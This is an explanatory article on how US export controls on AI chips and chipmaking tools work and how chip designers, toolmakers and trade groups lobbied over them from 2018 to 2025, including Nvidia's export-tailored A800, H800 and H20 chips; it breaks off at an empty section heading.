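# Semiconductor industry lobbying over US export controls on AI chips

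## How US chip export controls work and who lobbies over them

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a federal export licence before shipping certain advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The current set began in October 2022 and mainly targets China. Because the rules limit which customers they may serve, chip firms, equipment makers and their trade groups have lobbied over them ever since, mostly for looser terms. Some lawmakers, former officials, think tanks and AI companies have pushed for stricter ones.

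### Chips and the machines that make them

A chip, or semiconductor, is usually smaller than a postage stamp and holds billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw images for games, do many of those multiplications at once. That makes them more efficient for AI than an ordinary computer's central processor, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Developers train leading models on many thousands of GPUs wired together, and the computation behind such models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

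Few companies can supply this demand. Nvidia, by far the largest seller, and its rival AMD design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. TSMC buys its machines from a handful of toolmakers, among them Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the United States and a few democratic allies are the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs for making them, and argues that this concentration makes export controls possible. That description no longer quite fits chips, since Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, now has its own AI processors, but it fits the most advanced tools much better.

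Ansari gives three further reasons why governments regulate hardware to control AI. Large computing sites use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them, governments can deny buyers chips, and regulators can measure computing power. Software and data are much easier to copy and move.

Export controls also cover the tools used to make chips. A chip sold to China adds to the country's computing power, while a tool adds to its ability to make chips for years. The standard example is ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Dutch decision to block their export should, in principle, keep China from making two- and three-nanometre chips.

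### From statute to licence

The legal basis for US chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act gives the president broad power to control "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export laws, it does not expire. Its predecessor lapsed repeatedly, and presidents had to use emergency powers to keep the controls in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The act also contains language that suits industry lawyers. Under it, the government should use controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and should keep checking that they do not damage American technological leadership.

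BIS turns the statute into regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List, where each item has a classification number. AI chips come under 3A090, computers that contain them under 4A090, and many chipmaking tools under 3B001. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's number and destination.

An application then moves on a fixed timetable. Within nine days, BIS must approve it, give notice of a denial, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally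 to the president. The president has no deadline, but all earlier stages should finish within 90 days, not counting any pauses for information requests.

A company can also appeal a denial. One possible ground is "foreign availability", meaning that the buyer can get a comparable product, in sufficient quantity, from a non-American source. Congress has told the government to consider this since 1969. The chip industry makes a version of the same argument when it warns that Huawei will take any sale Nvidia loses.

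Whether an application succeeds depends heavily on the policy officials use to review it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved some chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions, and predicted about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The chips still require a licence, so lobbyists can gain a lot without getting any item removed from the control list.

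Two other instruments reach beyond the list of goods. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and BIS specifies for each one which items require a licence to send to it. A well-known gap is that a listing covers only the named company and its named subsidiaries, so unlisted affiliates can keep buying. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule extending listings to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed organisation. It suspended the rule that November after talks with China, and the suspension now runs to January 10, 2027.

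The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Its best-known use is against Huawei. From 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), any firm using American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei came under US controls. A factory in Taiwan that uses American machines, for example, needs US government permission to make chips for Huawei. BIS widened the rule in 2024 to cover more chips and chipmaking equipment.

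### How the rules measure a chip

The regulations do not ban chips by brand name. They set limits on two quantities, and the control-list text in the Federal Register (2025) defines both. Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts each multiplication and addition as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the number of bits in each input. If a chip runs at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

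Nvidia rates the main server version of its H100, for example, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The TPP is the same at 16 bits because the chip performs half as many operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity"), but the regulation excludes that figure.

Performance density is

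Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The die is the piece of silicon itself, and only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

| Control-list entry | A data-centre chip falls under it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
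| 3A090.b | TPP is 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density is 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 far exceeds the limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The density limit matters for smaller chips because, with a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could get round the controls by ordering more chips, each less powerful in total but just as advanced per square millimetre.

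Numerical limits encourage companies to design chips that fall just under them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best Nvidia chips exportable under the 2025 limits were models made mainly for export, and that the most powerful chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable one. They also point out that the performance limits ignore the size and speed of a chip's attached memory, which matter a great deal for AI, so a chip under the TPP limit can still be quite useful.

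The rules define chipmaking tools by what they can do. One type of lithography scanner falls under 3B001 if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one pattern on another to within 1.50 nanometres. One with an alignment error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres falls under a separate entry with its own licence terms. A change of a tenth of a nanometre in a technical note may therefore matter more to a toolmaker than a speech in the Senate.

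### What each group has at stake

Chip designers want to sell finished chips to Chinese customers. They usually argue in public that the revenue pays for research at home, and commenters also made this argument to BIS after the 2022 rules. Nvidia also has an interest in keeping developers on CUDA, its software platform, on which much of the world's AI code depends. Chinese developers who move to Huawei's hardware learn to work without CUDA. Nvidia faces pressure from Beijing as well. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 require the company to let customers in China buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

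Toolmakers worry more about competition from one another. If Applied Materials cannot ship a machine to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron can, the factory buys from Tokyo Electron instead. The US has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their rules, but differences remain. American toolmakers can therefore gain from either looser US controls or stricter allied ones. Their trade group is SEMI, whose members supply chipmaking equipment and materials in many countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents chip companies. In a comment to BIS, SIA (2025) said its members work across research, design and manufacture. Such varied members will find it easier to agree on asking for more consultation than on whose products should need a licence.

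Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have reasons both to support and to oppose tighter controls. They want to put chips in overseas data centres with little paperwork, and to rent computing power to foreign customers, which the chip rules generally do not prevent. But they compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. AI developers face the same competition for chips and also have Chinese rivals, which helps explain why some of them favour tighter controls.

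Security officials focus first on military use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, signals intelligence and military decision-making, and in surveillance of its own citizens. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, called controls on chips and chipmaking tools "one of the most powerful tools available to U.S. policymakers" in the testimony *Export Control Loopholes* (2025). Members of Congress are harder to classify. Both parties include China hawks, who want stricter limits on technology sales to China for security reasons, and many members also have chip plants, or hope to attract them, in their home states or districts.

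### Where a company can press its case

The least visible form of control is a private letter, in which BIS tells a single company that a particular product or customer now requires a licence, without publishing a rule. The requirement takes effect immediately. Under a change that BIS (2008) made to its end-use controls, an exporter who receives such notice may not complete even a shipment already in transit. In 2025, BIS imposed licence requirements on individual companies for Nvidia's H20 chip and for chip-design software. A letter has no public docket, so the company argues its case in meetings and calls, and outsiders learn of the letter if the company tells its investors or someone talks to the press.

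Rulemaking leaves a better record. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments first, so a rule can take effect on the day it appears. BIS often invites comments anyway and sometimes revises the text later. In its 2023 answers to comments, technical complaints did much better than objections of principle, though a technical change can be worth a lot of money. When companies complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", BIS agreed and wrote the TPP formula, working closely with a technical advisory committee that includes industry experts. It also corrected a control on technology that it had imposed by mistake. But it refused to exempt civilian computers containing only one controlled chip, and it rejected the claim that good corporate compliance makes further controls unnecessary. BIS replied to the economic objections in general that "those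 concerns cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security.

Congress can write into law what BIS would otherwise decide, and can bind a president who disagrees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls. A bill that stalls on its own may still pass as part of the NDAA, as the 2018 act did. A company that opposes a bill has an easier job than the bill's supporters, because it needs to block it at only one of several stages.

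The president holds the statutory power over export controls and hears the last licensing appeal. A presidential decision can become a rule quickly. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, an announcement on December 8, 2025 about chip sales to China became a BIS rule on January 15, 2026. Very few companies have a chief executive who can get a meeting with the president, but presidents also respond to other pressures. In July 2025, for example, BIS dropped the licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US firms. A policy change that pleases an industry is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the industry caused it.

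### What lobbying disclosure reports reveal

The main public record of this lobbying is the disclosure report that companies and lobbying firms file with Congress every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A company with its own lobbyists reports an estimate of its total spending on federal lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also names the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. A reader can learn, for example, that Nvidia's lobbyists worked on a particular export bill in a given quarter and contacted the Commerce Department.

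The report does not have to show whether the company supported the bill, which officials its lobbyists met or what they asked for. It also does not divide the money by issue, so one total can cover lobbying on both export licences and tax credits.

The legal definition of lobbying also excludes some of the industry's contact with officials. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their time for that employer on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who meets the president a few times a year falls well below that threshold and need not be named in disclosure filings. Written comments in a public rulemaking do not count as lobbying contacts, and neither does service on a federal advisory committee like the one that helped BIS define TPP. Most conversations with career licensing officers are also excluded, because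 within the executive branch the law covers only contacts with senior and political officials.

Adding companies' lobbying totals to those of outside lobbying firms counts some money twice, because a company's figure includes the fees it pays those firms, which report the same money in their own filings. Companies may also calculate their spending under the tax code's definition of lobbying rather than the disclosure law's, so two rivals with the same total may not have done the same amount of lobbying.

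## Chip designers respond to the first AI chip controls, 2018 to 2024

### Huawei and the Boston Consulting Group forecast

Chip firms disagreed with the government's China policy well before BIS wrote any rule about AI chips. The Trump administration began a tariff war with China in July 2018, against the industry's wishes, and in May 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, a large customer. In each of the next three quarters, the median leading US chip company reported a 4 to 9 percent fall in revenue.

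SIA commissioned Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, to estimate how much more damage trade restrictions could do. The resulting report, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), was an early and detailed version of the argument, still used by the industry, that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead, so broad restrictions weaken the country they are supposed to protect. Its baseline was 2018, when US firms had 48 percent of the world chip market and $226 billion in revenue, about $49 billion of it from Chinese device makers.

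They divided the market into 32 product lines and worked out how much Chinese companies bought in each and which non-US companies could supply it. If a non-US supplier had at least 10 percent of the world market, they assumed Chinese buyers would replace 50 to 100 percent of their American purchases. If the alternative suppliers were all small but together held at least 10 percent, they assumed buyers would replace 30 to 40 percent. Where US firms had over 90 percent of the market, they assumed no switching. They then ran two scenarios.

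| | Existing Entity List restrictions stay | Complete ban on sales to Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world market | falls from 48% to 40% | falls from 48% to 30% |
| US chip revenue | down $36 billion (16%) | down $83 billion (37%) |
| US research spending | down 13–25% | down 30–60% |
| US chip industry jobs | down 15,000 | down 37,000 |

The research figures deserve some suspicion. The low end of each range assumes that companies keep spending the same share of revenue on research. The high end assumes that executives choose to cut further to protect shareholder returns, which an export rule would not require.

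The revenue figure in the milder scenario also depends heavily on a guess about how Chinese customers would behave. Only about $8 billion of the $36 billion is business that the Entity List itself would stop. Some $19 billion comes from other Chinese customers who could still buy from American suppliers but switch because they fear being listed next. That fear was real, and Huawei's Mate 30 phone, released four months after the restrictions, had replacements for American parts that made up about 15 percent of its chip content. But nobody could know how far other firms would go in replacing American suppliers.

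The study is a poor guide to the effects of controls on AI chips. Neither scenario isolates them, and Varas and Varadarajan wrote before the AI boom, which has since lifted US chip sales far above their 2018 baseline. They also listed GPUs among the products that China could not readily buy elsewhere. Chinese companies would have to design their own substitutes, and only US vendors sold the advanced software for doing so. Much of the forecast loss comes from buyers switching quickly to existing rivals, which was therefore hardest for the type of chip that BIS later controlled. A defender of the study could reply that under a ban US companies lose the sale whether or not a rival exists, and that the ban gives Chinese designers a guaranteed market. Some of those designers were already working on AI chips in 2020.

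Even so, the numbers continued to circulate in Washington for a long time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the study in its *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling* fact sheet on how a break with China would affect chip firms' sales and jobs.

### The August 2022 letters and the October rule

The US government used private letters to impose the first controls aimed at AI chips. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the securities filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. AMD received a notice too. Fortune (2022) reported that both companies disclosed the notices five days later.

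Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in Chinese sales was at risk that quarter. The company had forecast total revenue of $5.9 billion for the quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2022), so roughly 7 percent was at risk. Nvidia warned that it could lose these sales if customers did not want its alternative products, which suggests it was already considering what else it could sell them.

Besides the two named chips, the letter covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 on both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, Converge Digest reported. A chip that fell short on either measure could still go to China without a licence.

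On October 7 BIS turned the letters into a rule for the whole industry, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2022) explained to its clients. The rule, which also covered chipmaking tools, kept the double test. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

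BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which scores 4,800 (600 × 8). The A100 performs 624 trillion, which scores 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100. It set a presumption of denial for most licence applications.

Companies had not seen a draft of the rule. They had sent in more than 100 questions by the time BIS briefed them six days later, according to Kendler (2022), the official who ran the briefing. BIS later counted 43 relevant written comments. In one, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap.

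Another commenter said the rule had already given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. In its reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) accepted that Chinese firms might try to take over lost American business, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself. It asked the public for specific information on what Chinese firms could produce. This gave the industry a reason to keep talking about Huawei, because by the bureau's own reasoning the control would have lost part of its purpose if a Chinese company could make a comparable chip.

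### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded in about a month, announcing the A800 in November 2022. It was a version of the A100 with links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with links cut from the H100's 900 to 400. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside as basically identical to the originals, except that the H800 also lost performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI mostly does not. Both chips still exceeded the performance limit, the A800 by only about 4 percent, but their slower links meant that they met only one of the two conditions for requiring a licence, so they didn't need one.

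The slower links did make the chips less efficient for training large models. Developers split this training across thousands of GPUs, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit waiting for data. BIS seems to have reasoned that chips that could not work together efficiently would be much less useful for training frontier models or building supercomputers.

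Good engineers can recover some of that loss, however, by programming each chip to calculate while its data is in transit and by reducing how much data the chips exchange. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly did both with a few thousand H800s, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. If Nvidia had switched off arithmetic units instead, buyers could not have restored them with software.

Nvidia had complied with the rules by designing its products to stay within the limits, and it told the government about those products. But the H800 had about three times the computing power of the A100, which BIS had set out to keep from China. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that if the 2022 limits were still the only ones, the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States would have only 3.54 times the computing power of the best one a Chinese customer could buy.

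### The July 2023 campaign

By the summer of 2023 the industry knew that the administration was preparing to tighten the limits. In the week of July 17 the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to argue against further restrictions. They met senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), also spoke out publicly at the time. In its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), SIA asked the government to hold off on further restrictions until officials had consulted industry and outside experts more extensively on the effects of the existing ones. It asked that any controls be narrow, clearly defined, consistently applied and coordinated with allies. It also argued that losing access to China would undermine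 the public investment made under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that gave the industry some $52 billion in support.

SIA's statement called China the largest market for "commodity semiconductors", the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, which the rule then in preparation hardly touched. It did not mention AI, Nvidia or the A800. This vagueness suited SIA's varied membership, because a firm that makes chips for washing machines had little reason to defend the H800 but good reason to fear Chinese retaliation, which the statement also warned about. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made a more pointed complaint, that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and will shut American companies out of the market.

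Before the chip executives' visit, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for an update to the October rule. The committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023) quotes him as saying, "The White House must put national security ahead of commercial interests." The Democratic administration was therefore under pressure from a leading Republican to tighten its controls in the same week that the companies told it the controls were too strong.

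Nvidia had only a small lobbying operation in Washington at this point and depended on SIA and on Huang's personal access to officials. Even for 2024, when it was one of the most valuable companies in the world, it reported spending less than $1 million on federal lobbying.

### The October 2023 rule

The campaign did not win the pause that SIA had asked for. Three months later, BIS dropped the test of link speed and replaced the limits with ones based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, measures that are still in use. BIS wrote in one reply to a comment that it had kept the link-speed test, but the limits it adopted do not include it. Without that test, the A800's TPP of 4,992 was enough to require a licence, and the H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold.

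BIS said it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Press reports had also described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, so BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

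However, the rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres, which included most of Nvidia's gaming cards. It also let companies ship data-centre chips in the lower of the two control tiers, 3A090.b, to China without applying for a licence if they notified BIS in advance. Both provisions helped chip designers, but BIS presented them as a way to concentrate on the chips that mattered for large AI systems, and there is no sign that they resulted from the July meetings.

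### The H20

Nvidia went back to its designs and produced the H20, which it built for the Chinese market and began selling there in 2024. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimetres, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

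The H20 is well below the thresholds of the upper tier, 3A090.a, but much closer to those of the lower tier. Its TPP is 32 points, or just over 1 percent, below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is slightly below the 3.2 at which that tier also covers chips with a lower TPP.

The density limit is also why Nvidia put such a slow processor on such a large die. Nvidia could have fitted the same computing power onto a smaller, cheaper die, but any die under 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the limit of 3.2. The limit made Nvidia use a lot of expensive silicon in each chip it sold to China, but it did not stop the sales.

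| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Covered by 2022 limits? | Covered by 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. But Nvidia restored the full link speed, because BIS no longer limited it, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is especially important for running a finished model, as opposed to training one.

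A language model produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's stored numbers from memory. A model with 70 billion of these numbers at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the model and can produce at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token takes only half a millisecond, so the H20's weak processor is idle most of the time anyway. The H100 has slower memory and can produce at most about 48 tokens per second.

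The H20's advantage shrinks as a company serves more people at once, because the chip can read the model's weights once and use them to generate every user's next token. By this simple calculation, the processor becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. Training is also mostly arithmetic, and the H20 is far slower at it. Chinese customers were therefore getting a chip that was mediocre for training models but quite good for running them, at a time when BIS's stated concern was mainly training.

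At a defence conference in California in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, she would restrict its export the next day.

Raimondo didn't do that with the H20. In 2024 BIS began to restrict the fast memory itself, but, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the new entry excluded memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not cover the H20's memory. Nvidia kept selling the chip in China without a licence for the rest of Raimondo's time in office. Fortune reported that the US government did not require a licence until April 2025, under a new administration.

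## Equipment makers lobby over chipmaking tools, 2018 to 2025

Equipment makers argued in Washington mainly that foreign rivals would make any sale they lost. Nvidia could respond to a new limit by selling a slower chip, but equipment makers had less room to adapt their products because many of the tool rules depended on who was buying.

### What the tools do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film, lithography tools project a pattern onto it with light, and etching tools cut the pattern into the film. Inspection tools look for defects and measure whether the layers line up. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.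 The five toolmakers the committee investigated have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. ASML dominates lithography and KLA specialises in inspection, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete in deposition and etching.

Lithography gets the most attention because it largely determines how small a chip's features can be. A standard approximation is

Smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

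The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but is around 0.3 in good production. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and raise the aperture to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. They can print features of about 43 nanometres (0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35) in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an aperture of only 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres.

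A fab without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting each one across several DUV exposures. This adds steps and defects, and the exposures must line up almost perfectly, which is why the US limits on lithography machines refer to alignment error. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made chips this way at the "7-nanometre node", which is now the name of a generation of technology rather than the measurement of a particular part. ASML told the House committee that yields at 3 to 5 nanometres would probably be too low to make economic sense.

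The newest chips also need very precise deposition and etching. To make some modern transistors, for example, a fab must remove silicon-germanium from between layers of silicon without damaging the silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) therefore restricts wet-processing tools that can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. But many etching, deposition and inspection tools are "node-agnostic", meaning a fab can use the same machine to make a car chip or an AI processor. A rule narrow enough to spare ordinary chip production therefore leaves those machines available for advanced production.

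### ASML's extreme ultraviolet sale

The first big dispute was over a machine made by the Dutch company ASML. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell it to a Chinese customer for $150 million, according to ITPro's *Report claims US pressured Dutch government to scrap China trade deal*. US officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch that year.

US officials had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale of ASML's EUV machine to China because they could not easily block it themselves. The US could require a licence for many foreign-made goods shipped to China only if American components made up more than 25 percent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it was below that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Dutch government did not renew ASML's export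 licence, and ASML never shipped the machine. In January 2020 the US ambassador publicly confirmed the pressure, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

No American company made a competing machine, so this block did not take a sale from a US toolmaker, but the next proposals threatened US sales.

### Huawei, SMIC and the trade groups

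In early 2020 the Commerce Department was preparing to require licences for foreign fabs that used American tools to make chips for Huawei. SEMI (2020), the toolmakers' trade group, warned against new unilateral controls. It also joined SIA and seven other groups in a letter asking Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to take public comments first, according to Evertiq's *U.S. chipmaking industry seeks to slow export rule changes*.

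Commerce issued the rule in May and widened it in August. SEMI responded that even the narrower May version had given foreign fabs a reason to avoid American tools and had already cost $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. That was a tiny sum for an industry that sells tens of billions of dollars of equipment a year. SEMI worried more that fabs that replaced American machines to escape US jurisdiction might not buy American ones again.

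The industry did better over SMIC. When BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and reviewed applications for other tools case by case. Very few tools met that definition, since most also work at older nodes. Within days, Republican lawmakers complained in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Commerce re Entity Listing for the SMIC* (2020) that the rules would be "utterly ineffective".

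Licensing records later partly supported them. One toolmaker submitted 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024, and another submitted 66 over almost the same period. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS approved 149 of the 262 and denied 27. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS approved about 85 percent of the applications it decided. The committee thought the approved items were very likely not advanced tools, but its data did not specify what they were.

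In a letter to the incoming Biden administration, SEMI asked for a joint regime among the few countries that export chip technology, which it preferred to unilateral rules. It also asked the administration to reduce the backlog of licence applications.

### The October 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule that restricted AI chips went further on tools. It controlled certain machines by their technical features and required a licence for almost any American item going to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips, even if the item itself was not advanced. BIS set the thresholds for advanced chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below for logic, 18 nanometres or below for working memory (DRAM) and 128 layers or more for storage memory (NAND).

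A third part of the rule required US citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced Chinese fabs, for example by servicing a machine, even when the equipment was foreign. This part took effect on October 12, five days after BIS released the rule, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

The same day, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the rule would cut its sales that quarter by about $400 million, or 6 percent of the revenue it had forecast. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told analysts that the company had been working with government officials and that the controls had not surprised it.

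The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) made the industry's fullest case, arguing that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless allies soon imposed similar controls. Otherwise, it said, foreign companies would make the sales that American companies lost, spend the income on research, and supply China with the technology the US meant to deny it. SIA also warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts, because a machine with no US content or technology falls outside US jurisdiction. Some, it said, would do this even where no rule applied to them, because the rules were hard to understand.

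SIA mainly asked BIS to persuade allied governments to restrict their own citizens in the same way. If that failed, SIA wanted licences for civilian sales wherever a comparable foreign product was available.

BIS answered comments on the tool controls a year later, without naming the companies behind each request.

| Request | BIS's answer in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Wait for allies before imposing controls | Refused, citing urgency |
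| Let US staff keep working for American and allied companies in China | Agreed, for companies without majority Chinese ownership |
| Stop controlling basic items, such as screws and tubing, sent to Chinese toolmakers | Agreed; kept the control for items on the Commerce Control List |
| Allow China to develop tools for older chips | Refused, because such tools could also help make advanced chips |
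| Drop a control on cobalt-coating tools that also caught machines for much older chips | Agreed |
| Replace the blanket presumption of denial | Partly agreed; eased reviews where a foreign substitute exists and for US and allied buyers |
| Publish a full list of restricted fabs | Declined, but promised to name more of them on the Entity List |

BIS also let US and allied toolmakers keep buying less sensitive parts from Chinese suppliers until the end of 2025. These concessions were valuable, and the easier reviews came close to SIA's fallback request. The same rule was more precise than before, but it also added more types of deposition, etching and lithography equipment to the control list.

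### The Netherlands and Japan

In 2023 the US persuaded its two most important partners, Japan and the Netherlands, to restrict exports of chipmaking tools. Japan restricted 23 types of tool from July. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models, and those controls were fully in force by January 2024.

In October 2023, BIS cut the 25 percent threshold for American content to zero for some lithography machines, so a single American part could bring one under US control. In practice, this extended US controls to ASML's next models down, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but only when they were going to advanced fabs. The Dutch took over licensing of these two models in September 2024. Chinese buyers had already adapted. According to the House committee, they ordered nearly three times as many NXT:1980i machines in 2024 as in 2023, purportedly for fabs making older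 chips.

SIA was not satisfied with allies' alignment with US controls, writing in January 2024 that the results "fall well short of the rhetoric" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024). Allies had adopted similar lists of machines but had not matched the US controls on particular customers. Tokyo Electron could therefore often sell an ordinary etching tool to a Chinese fab that Lam needed a licence to supply. SIA also complained of unequal treatment among American firms, and asked BIS to speed up a company's application once the agency had licensed a competitor's comparable product.

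Fabs depend on toolmakers for spare parts and repairs, and US firms also faced limits on this work that their foreign rivals mostly did not. In April 2024 Washington was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold to China before the Dutch controls began, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Donald Trump, Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reported.

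### The December 2024 package

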